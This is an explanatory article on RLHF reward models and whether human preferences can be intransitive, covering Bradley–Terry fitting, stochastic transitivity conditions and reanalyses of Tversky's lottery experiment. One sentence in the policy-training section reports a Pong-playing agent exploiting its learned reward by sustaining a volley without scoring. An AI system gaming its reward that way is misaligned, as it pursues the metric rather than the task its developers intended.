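# Intransitive human preferences and the limits of scalar reward models

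## How pairwise comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. A person picks the better of two outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any output, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of what developers now do to a language model after its initial training. Other parts teach the model to follow instructions, or reward it for answers that a program can check. Preference training covers qualities such as tone and style, which programs cannot check.

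A scalar reward model gives each output a single number. If output A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. But people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are called intransitive, and a scalar reward model cannot reproduce them.

### Why comparisons and not grades

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a reward function that somebody has written, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the cook wanted. People also can't demonstrate the task if the robot's body is too unlike a human one. Recognising success is much easier,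 and the researchers used such judgements to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips in less than an hour, with 900 comparisons of short video clips.

They asked for comparisons instead of a grade on each clip because people gave consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a more recent study of aesthetic judgements, illustrates the problem with grades. On a scale from 1 to 5, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A 3 from a harsh annotator does not mean the same thing as a 3 from a generous one, so averaging them is awkward. When annotators compared pairs instead, their rankings agreed modestly better with the group consensus, with rank correlations of 0.777 to 0.923, compared with 0.714 to 0.870 for grades. Annotators still differed in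 how often they declared a tie between pairs. Some never did, while one did so in about a quarter of cases.

Comparisons can also have a statistical advantage over grades. Suppose a grade is the sum of a part that depends on the answer and a part that depends only on the question, because some questions attract high marks whatever the answer. Subtracting the grades of two answers to the same question cancels the second part. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that this helps when the reward model cannot represent the question-only part. They also prove that it can hurt when the reward model is linear in known features, because if the bias is small, subtracting may add more error from estimation noise than it removes from bias.

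The experiments are mixed in the same way. Christiano and colleagues ran a test in which a program with access to the true reward answered in place of people, which removed human inconsistency. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. So the case for comparisons rests mostly on people finding them easy to make reliably, and less on the data being better in general. In practice, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with his book, almost everyone trains on pairs with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and keeps any grades as supplementary data.

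A rater who compares answers in pairs can express a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible with numerical grades because numbers have a fixed order.

### Collecting the comparisons

A rater, either a person or an AI model standing in for one, judges which of two responses is better. A response may be a text answer to a prompt or, in a control task, a whole trajectory of actions. The system being trained is a policy, which here means a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, so it may give different responses to the same prompt.

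The standard example of the full procedure is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Then they judged the resulting model's own responses on some 33,000 prompts. To save time, each contractor saw between four and nine responses to a prompt and ranked them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. (A ranking has a top and a bottom, so no contractor could record a cycle within one sitting, whatever they thought of the responses. Cycles could enter this dataset only through disagreement between raters or between sittings.)

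The contractors whose judgements went into training agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Because raters often disagree, the theory represents the preference between two responses as a probability rather than a single verdict. The preference function P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers response A to response B. If a tie counts as half a choice for each response, P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) add up to 1, and P(A ≻ A) is 0.5.

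Pairwise comparisons apply to policies as well as responses. One policy's win rate over another is the probability that a rater prefers its response to the other's on the same prompt. Developers routinely report win rates. For example, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time.

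Real datasets almost never show the preference function directly. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast a public chatbot leaderboard with typical reward-modelling data. The leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one pair, so there are half as many comparisons as responses. We can't estimate P(A ≻ B) directly from such data or detect a cycle among three responses. The reward model has to predict the preferences that raters didn't provide, and its predictions depend on the assumptions behind it.

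### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Write r(A) for the number it gives to response A; the prompt stays fixed and drops out of the notation. To connect these numbers with the raters' choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

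P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because only differences matter, adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so developers can set the zero point anywhere.

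Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a rater chose response w and rejected response l, the loss for that comparison is the negative log-likelihood

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. When the two rewards are equal the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 it falls to 0.13, and if the chosen response trails by 2 it rises to 2.13. Each comparison thus pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and the push is strongest where the current rewards have the order wrong.

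Sun and colleagues spell out what the formula assumes about raters. Every response has a fixed value. Each rater adds a personal bias towards or against each response to its value, and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between a rater's two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair of responses. Under these assumptions, each rater is perfectly consistent, and disagreement between raters is noise around values that they share.

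Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply along a chain. If raters choose A over B with probability 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If they also choose B over C with probability 0.6, the odds of A against C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.69. This prediction is easy to check by comparing A with C, but the model doesn't require that comparison. That is very convenient when each response is compared only once, and Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. But if preferences formed a cycle, with raters usually choosing C over A, the prediction would be wrong.

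### Training the policy

In the last step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Unchecked, this goes wrong because the reward model is reliable only for the kind of response that raters have judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.

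Language-model developers deal with this by penalising the policy for moving away from the model they started with, the reference policy. They maximise

(average reward of the policy's responses) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

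The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns a modest lead in reward into near certainty, so the policy depends heavily on which response has the highest reward.

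Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the same objective but fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Ten raters and three answers

Now suppose that ten raters compare three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Each rater has a definite ranking, from best to worst:

- three raters rank them A, B, C
- three rank them B, C, A
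- three rank them C, A, B
- one ranks them C, B, A

Six of the ten raters put A above B (those in the first and third groups). Six put B above C (the first and second groups). Seven put C above A (everyone outside the first group). Each cell in the table below gives the win rate, which is the probability that a random rater prefers the row's answer to the column's.

| | against A | against B | against C |
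|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

So P(A ≻ B) = 0.6, P(B ≻ C) = 0.6 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.7. These preferences form a cycle because most choices favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. Whichever answer the policy gives, most raters would prefer one of the others.

No three rewards can be ordered to match these majorities:

1. Matching the first two requires r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), and therefore r(A) > r(C).
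2. Matching the third requires r(C) > r(A), which contradicts line 1.

The proof applies to any model in which the response with the higher number wins more than half the time. This includes the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model, which uses a Gaussian curve instead of a logistic one. More data or a larger network would not help. Given that A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, but the true figure is 30%.

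Each of the ten raters in the example is consistent, as Sun and colleagues' account of raters requires, and the cycle appears only when their choices are pooled. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in voting in the eighteenth century. The example violates the assumption that raters share the same values and differ only by noise, because these ten want systematically different things. A single person could in principle also produce a cycle by attending to different qualities in different pairs, but that would be more surprising.

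The ten raters are invented, and real raters may not have preferences like theirs. Lambert says in his lecture that fitting a scalar reward relies on a 1947 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which derives a single utility function from a few axioms about preferences. One of these axioms is transitivity, which he says complex preferences can violate, though he gives no measurements. If real preferences do cycle, we need to know how training handles them, since it will assign numbers to A, B and C whether or not any three numbers fit. And if the response with the highest reward is no longer the one raters want, the policy needs a different objective.

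## What transitivity means when choices vary

People often choose differently when they face the same pair of options again, as noted by Amos Tversky, the psychologist whose 1969 experiment is the best-known study of intransitive preferences. This makes cycles harder to recognise. The ordinary definition of transitivity doesn't directly apply to someone who picks A over B seven times out of ten. We first have to decide what "prefers" means for such a person, and that decision determines which data count as a violation.

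P(A ≻ B) can describe the choices of one person who answers many times or of many raters who answer once each, and the definitions below apply to both.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Tversky took a person to prefer A to B if they choose A at least half the time. If that relation is transitive, the choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(A ≻ B) ≥ 0.5 and P(B ≻ C) ≥ 0.5, then P(A ≻ C) ≥ 0.5.

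The ten raters of the previous section violate weak stochastic transitivity, because majorities favour A over B and B over C but only 30% favour A over C. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) explains that the condition holds exactly when options can be given numerical scores such that one scores at least as high as another if and only if people choose it over the other at least half the time. A scalar reward can therefore get the direction of every comparison right only if weak stochastic transitivity holds.

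It takes no account of how large the majorities are, and treats 51% and 99% alike. Two stricter conditions, which *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) sets beside the weak one, start from the same two majorities and ask for more:

- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(A ≻ C) is at least the smaller of P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C).
- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(A ≻ C) is at least the larger of the two.

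If people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, they must choose A over C at least 50% of the time under the weak condition, 60% under the moderate one and 80% under the strong one. (Definitions of the moderate form differ slightly. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) requires P(A ≻ C) to exceed the smaller probability unless all three are equal.)

Strong stochastic transitivity can also be defined as the existence of a ranking in which, whenever A stands above B, A is chosen at least as often as B against every other option. *To stay discovered* (2018) proves the two definitions equivalent. Choices between gambles can violate this condition without forming a cycle. In *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues (2018) simulated a person choosing between gambles and guaranteed sums of money. One gamble gave an 80% chance of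 40, and the other a 25% chance of 180. Against a guaranteed 28, the simulated person took the 80% gamble 91% of the time and the 25% gamble 61% of the time. Against a guaranteed 32, those figures fell to 1% and 35%. Neither gamble is chosen more often against both sums, so strong stochastic transitivity fails, although the model satisfies the weak form.

### Rankings that change between choices

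Weak stochastic transitivity amounts to holding a vote among a person's choices on different occasions, and votes can cycle even when every voter is consistent. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, therefore reject it as a test of whether individuals are consistent. They propose a mixture model instead. At any moment a person is in some mental state, and each state comes with a complete ranking of the options. The state may change between one choice and the next, so

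P(A ≻ B) = the total probability of all rankings that put A above B.

For a pool of raters, each rater's ranking takes the place of a mental state.

The model places no limit on which rankings occur or how often, yet it restricts the choice probabilities through the triangle inequality:

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose a ranking gains one point if A is above B, gains another if B is above C, and loses one if A is above C. A ranking that gains both points must also have A above C, so it loses one. Every ranking therefore scores at most 1, and so does any average over rankings.

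Since P(A ≻ C) = 1 − P(C ≻ A), the same inequality can take the form

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2.

A mixture of consistent rankings can thus produce a cycle, but the three win rates around it average at most two thirds. If 70% of choices favoured A over B, 70% favoured B over C and 70% favoured C over A, no mixture of consistent rankings could produce these rates.

With up to five options, some mixture of rankings reproduces the choice probabilities if every triple of options satisfies the triangle inequality. With six or more, further conditions are necessary, and their number grows so fast that a complete list soon becomes impractical.

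### Two advisors

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented advisors. Each time Jim meets his advisor, he offers her a choice between two of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times, and C over A 20 times. Jim concludes that her preferences are irrational and thinks of switching to Bob's advisor, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time.

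Jim's advisor explains that she always chooses the place closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni center, and the places from nearest to farthest are A, B, C. On Wednesdays she is next to the library, and the order is B, C, A. On Fridays she is across the street from the coffee shop, and the order is C, A, B. A is closer than B on two of the three days, B is closer than C on two, and C is closer than A on two. Her choices therefore violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though she follows a consistent ranking each day. They just satisfy the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

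Bob's advisor satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, since his majority choice in each pair follows the order A, B, C. But 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 1. Distance therefore can't explain his choices, no matter where he teaches. If A is farther than B on at most 10% of occasions and B is farther than C on at most 10%, then A must be closer than C on at least 80%, but he chooses A over C on only 70%.

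Neither condition therefore implies the other. Although the triangle inequality allows some cycles, it rules out more combinations of win rates than weak stochastic transitivity does. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* represents all possible combinations of three win rates as points in a cube, and calculates that weak stochastic transitivity allows three quarters of the cube while the triangle inequality allows two thirds. For five options, weak stochastic transitivity allows about 12% of the possible combinations and the triangle inequalities allow 5%.

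How badly this reflects on Bob's advisor depends on whether Bob makes mistakes. If each of his choices follows a definite set of preferences between the pairs, that set must be a cycle at least a tenth of the time, because his three win rates sum to 2.1 and only a cyclic set can raise the sum above 2. But he might instead have the fixed ranking A, B, C and choose wrongly 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% on the third. The mixture model doesn't allow for such errors. Regenwetter and colleagues think it reasonable to attribute violations to error when a person answers almost the same way every time, but unsatisfying when the supposed error rate approaches one half. A person who must choose between two options also can't report indifference, so a violation may come from how they break ties.

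The mixture model also assumes that each choice reflects a single state. In the model of Navarro-Martinez and colleagues, a person instead samples many states and then chooses by the average difference in value. Average differences add up (A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C), so this person has a stable ranking if they deliberate for long enough. If Jim's advisor minimised her average walk over the week, her choices would no longer form a cycle either. The same states can produce a cycle or a ranking, depending on whether the averaging comes before or after the choice.

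### Where Bradley–Terry belongs

Bradley–Terry is much stricter than any of these conditions. If r(A) ≥ r(B) ≥ r(C), the reward gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C, so P(A ≻ C) is at least the larger of P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C). Bradley–Terry therefore implies strong stochastic transitivity, which implies the moderate form, which implies the weak form. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) gives this order and puts Thurstone's model in the same position as Bradley–Terry. The triangle inequality follows from the moderate form. If P(A ≻ C) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, subtracting it from their sum leaves at most the larger one, which can't exceed 1.

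Bradley–Terry also makes the odds multiply along a chain, as the previous section showed, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Write logit p for log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Then:

1. Under Bradley–Terry, logit P(A ≻ B) = r(A) − r(B), and likewise for the other pairs.
2. Hence logit P(A ≻ B) + logit P(B ≻ C) + logit P(C ≻ A) = r(A) − r(B) + r(B) − r(C) + r(C) − r(A) = 0.

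This additivity condition must hold for every triple. For the ten raters, the sum is 0.41 + 0.41 + 0.85, or about 1.66, instead of 0. Equivalently, the three odds should multiply to 1, but 1.5 × 1.5 × 2.33 = 5.25.

| | P(A ≻ B) | P(B ≻ C) | P(C ≻ A) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality | Product of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's advisor | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | fails | holds | 8 |
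| Bob's advisor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | holds | fails | 34.7 |
| Ten raters | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | fails | holds | 5.25 |
| Any Bradley–Terry model | varies | varies | varies | holds | holds | 1 |

Bob's advisor, who has no majority cycle, is the furthest from additivity. A large departure from Bradley–Terry is therefore no sign of a cycle.

Assuming only weak stochastic transitivity is of little use for predicting missing comparisons. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how accurately all the choice probabilities can be estimated from a single comparison of each pair. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the best possible method does nearly as well as under Bradley–Terry, though it may take too much computation to use. If only the moderate or weak form holds, the worst-case error is almost as bad as with no assumption.

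### Cycles, non-additive preferences and noise

When somebody reports that human choices don't fit Bradley–Terry, they may mean that preferences cycle, that preferences are transitive but not additive, or that the choices are noisy. If majority preferences cycle, no scalar reward can match all of them. Non-additive preferences may still have a consistent ranking, and Bradley–Terry already allows for noise.

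Shah and colleagues give an example of non-additive preferences with four cars, numbered from most to least comfortable, that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. If one car goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre, buyers always choose it. Otherwise they tend to choose the more comfortable car, with probabilities that depend on the pair: 6/8 for car 1 over car 2, 5/8 for car 3 over car 4, and 7/8 for car 1 over car 3. They always choose car 2 over car 4, because the difference in fuel economy is 12. The ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4, and strong stochastic transitivity holds. But buyers choose car 1 over car 2 more often than car 3 over car 4, so under any single score the gap between cars 1 and 3 would have to exceed the gap between cars 2 and 4. The choices imply the opposite, because buyers choose car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8 but always choose car 2 over car 4. Replacing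 the logistic curve with another S-shaped curve would not help, because buyers are weighing two qualities that a single score cannot represent separately.

In that example a single score at least gives the right order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that a fitted score can get even the order wrong. Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose that player 1 beats players 2 and 3 55% of the time each, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. There is no cycle, and player 1 is the best. But if each pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings put player 2 on top, because its frequent wins over player 3 outweigh its slightly losing record against player 1. The ratings predict that player 2 beats player 1 about 61% of the time, but the true figure is 45%. The example satisfies only moderate stochastic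 transitivity. Under the strong form, this error can't happen when all pairs play equally often, because the better player has at least as many total wins.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, one for strength and one for how consistently the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. They fitted this model to 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy game, all from strong players. For pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the fitted model was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. By "transitive" they mean that the largest component of the results is transitive, so smaller cycles may remain. These game data are not direct evidence about raters, but they make it hard to treat a poor Elo fit as proof of cycles.

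Noise can create cycles in a dataset even when the underlying preferences have none. A rater with the fixed ranking A, B, C who slips on 10% of comparisons will give cyclic answers in 9% of rounds through the three pairs. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer soon removes these cycles. A rater who is indifferent and picks at random gives cyclic answers in a quarter of rounds, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. Repetition doesn't help in this case, because the majority answers still form a cycle a quarter of the time for any odd number of repetitions. Researchers who count cycles therefore need to know how many to expect from chance.

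Failing to find a significant cycle does not establish transitivity either. Most tests start from the hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity holds and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset will usually pass. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead starts from the hypothesis that the condition fails and looks for evidence that it holds. Finding enough evidence takes a lot of data when preferences are weak. If people choose A over B, B over C and A over C 55% of the time each, Toyoda's formula implies that about 420 comparisons of each pair give a roughly even chance of confirming transitivity at the usual 5% level. The test also requires the same number of comparisons for every pair. Toyoda leaves the extension to sparse data, where some pairs are never compared, for future work, so the test can't yet confirm transitivity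 in typical reward-modelling data.

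## Whether individual people have cyclic preferences

Machine-learning papers that propose alternatives to scalar reward models often cite Tversky's 1969 experiment as proof that people's preferences cycle. Psychologists have disputed that experiment since 1985, when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in its statistics. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later publications that treated Tversky's result as established, and fewer than ten that acknowledged the correction.

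Later work, which makes a better case than Tversky's own analysis did, suggests that a minority of people have cyclic preferences, at least among options that researchers designed to produce them. This matters because giving each rater a separate reward model would remove cycles that come only from pooling raters, like the cycle among the ten raters, but not cycles within one person's preferences.

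### Tversky's five lotteries

The mathematician Kenneth May reported in 1954 that some people gave cyclic answers when they compared options in pairs. His respondents judged each pair once, so he could not tell a cyclic preference from a mistake, or from a random choice between options that the respondent liked equally. Tversky instead asked the same people the same questions many times.

He used five lotteries. From each lottery to the next, the prize falls by 25 cents and the chance of winning rises by 1/24. The table shows the lotteries and participant 3's choices, which Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reprint in *Violations of transitive preference*. Each percentage is the share of 20 choices in which participant 3 chose the row's lottery over the column's.

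| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | over B | over C | over D | over E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | | 80% | 65% | 40% |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | | | 95% | 80% |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | | | | 100% |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | | | | |

Between neighbouring lotteries, this person chose the one with the larger prize at least 75% of the time. But between A and E, where the chances of winning differ most, they chose the one with the better chance 75% of the time. Their majority choices form a cycle: A over B, B over C, C over D, D over E, and E over A.

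Participant 3 was one of eight students Tversky selected from an initial group of 18. All 18 chose three times between each pair of neighbouring lotteries and three times between A and E. Tversky invited back only the eight who tended to take the larger prize between neighbours and the better chance between A and E. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times between the lotteries in each of the ten possible pairs, with unrelated choices in between. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money. Tversky reported that five of the eight significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. He did not test the other ten students further, so we can't infer from his experiment how common cycles are.

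### How a person could arrive at a cycle

Tversky explained these choices by a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. It resembles alphabetical order, which goes by the first letter and looks at the second only if the first letters match. Here the person looks first at the chance of winning but treats a small difference as a tie. If the chances differ by more than some threshold, the person takes the better chance. Otherwise they take the larger prize. With a threshold of 2/24, the rule produces a cycle:

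1. A and B differ by 1/24, so the prize decides and the person takes A.
2. B and D differ by 2/24, which does not exceed the threshold, so the person takes B.
3. A and D differ by 3/24, so the chance decides and the person takes D.

Tversky's paper described a second mechanism, the additive difference model, in which people use all the information. They weigh how much better one lottery's prize is against how much better the other's chance of winning is. Tversky proved that such a person's preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only under restrictive conditions. A cycle can arise if, as the lotteries get further apart, the advantage in chance grows faster than the advantage in prize.

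Ranyard and colleagues reduce this model to a formula with two numbers. If d is the number of steps between two lotteries (1 for A and B, 4 for A and E), then

logit P(person takes the larger prize) = a₀ + a₁d.

For participant 3, the best estimates are a₀ = 2.94 and a₁ = −1.00. The formula then predicts that this person takes the larger prize 88% of the time at one step, 72% at two, 49% at three and 26% at four. The actual averages were 88%, 72%, 50% and 25%.

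A scalar reward cannot represent the constant a₀. Under Bradley–Terry, leads add up along a chain, so if every one-step lead is the same, the two-step lead must be exactly twice as large, and a₀ must be zero. The preferred direction then never changes with distance.

### The dispute over the statistics

For each participant, Tversky compared the best fit consistent with weak stochastic transitivity with the fit of a model that allowed any win rates, and judged the difference against the standard chi-square distribution. But weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and when someone's choices violate it, the best transitive fit lies on the edge of what the inequalities permit, so the difference doesn't follow that distribution. Iverson and Falmagne corrected for this and found a significant violation in only one of the eight participants. Ranyard and colleagues later applied more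 accurate methods to the same data and found significant violations in three.

Regenwetter and colleagues reject weak stochastic transitivity as a test of individuals, so they applied the triangle inequalities to Tversky's data instead. Six of the eight participants had win rates that broke at least one inequality, but the violation was clearly significant only for participant 3 (p = 0.01) and borderline for participant 6 (p = 0.05). Because Tversky had selected these eight participants for choices that appeared cyclic, Regenwetter and colleagues suggested that the one clear violation might be due to chance.

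They also reanalysed 107 data sets from other studies, including May's. In 12 of them the win rates fell outside what a mixture of rankings allows, and in four the violation was significant. A test at the 5% level could produce four significant violations by chance. These data sets are poor evidence about individuals, because each pooled answers from many people, and a few people with cyclic preferences could easily go undetected among many without them.

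Their own experiment is more informative. They recruited 18 students without a pretest and had each choose 20 times between every pair in three sets of lotteries. One set was Tversky's, with prizes raised to between $22.40 and $28. In another, all five lotteries had the same expected value, which should make the choice harder. The third offered prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. One student significantly violated the triangle inequalities in both cash sets, and nobody did in the third set. To check that the test could detect violations, the researchers simulated 1,000 random sets of win rates that broke the inequalities, and the test rejected 77% of them. This suggests that the test can detect violations in general, but the simulated win rates did not resemble any particular cycle that a person might have.

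Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of intransitive preferences. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence was weak but thought their method could miss real cycles. He pointed to one of their 18 students, who passed their test despite choosing lottery A over B 90% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80%, and D over A 80%. The complete cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds. If each choice had independently followed some transitive ranking, the probability of 12 or more such rounds would be at most 0.008. Birnbaum cautioned that the result may still be luck, because there were five ways to pick four lotteries out of five.

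### What win rates cannot show

Birnbaum's main objection applies to any test that uses only win rates. He imagines 100 rounds in which a person compares A with B, B with C, and A with C. Suppose one person switches between three rankings, each in about a third of the rounds, as Jim's advisor did. A second person has the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in 66 rounds and the reverse cycle in the other 34. Both people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A about two thirds of the time each, and both satisfy the triangle inequality. Yet the first person never has a cyclic preference, while the second always does. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which answers came from the same round, and Tversky's surviving records don't include that.

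Win rates can still rule out the innocent explanations in some cases. Suppose that someone's ranking of the options changes over time and that they also slip with probability e, which is below one half and the same in both directions. If they truly prefer one option in a share t of rounds, they will choose it in a share

q = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e, which gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(t − ½).

Slips therefore pull every win rate towards one half. If all three win rates around a cycle are above one half, the true shares must be at least as high. If the win rates also add up to more than 2, so do the true shares, which is impossible for any mixture of rankings. Participant 3 chose A over C 70% of the time, C over E 80% and E over A 75%, which adds up to 2.25. Changing rankings and occasional slips can't explain this, even together. Either the participant's preferences cycled, or the results from 20 choices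 per pair were misleading by chance.

Luck seems unlikely given the p-value of 0.01, but the calculation assumes that the 20 choices are independent, which Birnbaum doubts. When he compared rounds in the data of Regenwetter and colleagues, he found that 15 of the 18 students made the same choices less often the further apart the rounds were. If preferences drift slowly, 20 choices carry less information than 20 independent ones, and the usual tests will find significant violations too often. Regenwetter and several co-authors disputed Birnbaum's later tests of independence, but he has stood by those tests.

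### Separating slips from preferences

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, estimates the rate of slips from the data. Each choice appears twice within a session, with other choices in between. The model assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same during a session, so anyone who answers the same question in two different ways has slipped exactly once. If the error rate is e, this happens with probability 2e(1 − e), so an error rate of 10% corresponds to disagreement on 18% of repeated choices. Each pair of options can have its own error rate.

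Three pairs, each shown twice, give 64 possible combinations of answers. The model uses the frequencies of these combinations to estimate how often people hold each of the eight possible patterns of true preference (six rankings and two cycles). Researchers then set the frequency of both cycles to zero and check whether the model fits significantly worse. The model allows preferences to change between sessions, and these changes don't count as errors or cycles.

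Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, gave Tversky's lotteries to hundreds of people and found that very few repeated a cyclic pattern. Birnbaum reports that in one condition, where the prizes were 100 times as large, an estimated 1% of the 327 participants had truly cyclic preferences among the three lotteries analysed. Among the 183 people who answered most consistently, 77% shared a single ranking and another 9% had the reverse ranking. Cycles were slightly more common, but still rare, in an experiment that showed the chances of winning as pie charts without numbers.

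### Bayesian reanalyses

In 2014, Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober compared models using Bayes factors instead of significance tests. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's probability under one model to its probability under another, with each probability averaged over the model's possible parameter values. It can favour either model. They found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight participants, and against the triangle inequalities for three. They also collected new data, and still titled their paper *Transitive in Our Preferences, but Transitive in Different Ways*.

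For Participant 1, the result depends on the statistical method. Regenwetter and colleagues found this person's choices compatible with the triangle inequalities (p = 0.34). In their reanalysis, Ranyard and colleagues found a Bayes factor of about ten to one against the inequalities, compared with a model that allowed any win rates. Both results can be correct, because the significance test requires only that some mixture of rankings come close to the observed choices, while the Bayes factor averages over all the mixtures, most of which predict the choices badly.

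Ranyard and colleagues carried out the most extensive comparison. They used Tversky's data and four replications that used his lotteries, adjusted for inflation and currency, with at least ten choices per pair. For each person, they identified the model with the strongest support. The candidates were the additive difference formula, a version of the lexicographic semiorder with errors, several transitive models, and a model that allowed any win rates. The table counts the people for whom one of Tversky's two mechanisms had the strongest support and the estimates implied a majority cycle.

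| Data | Selected by pretest? | People with data | Majority cycle | Cycle and broken triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky (1969) | yes | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Montgomery (1977) | yes | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Kalenscher and others (2010) | no | 30 | 16 | 11 |
| Regenwetter and others (2011) | no | 18 | 4 | 0 |
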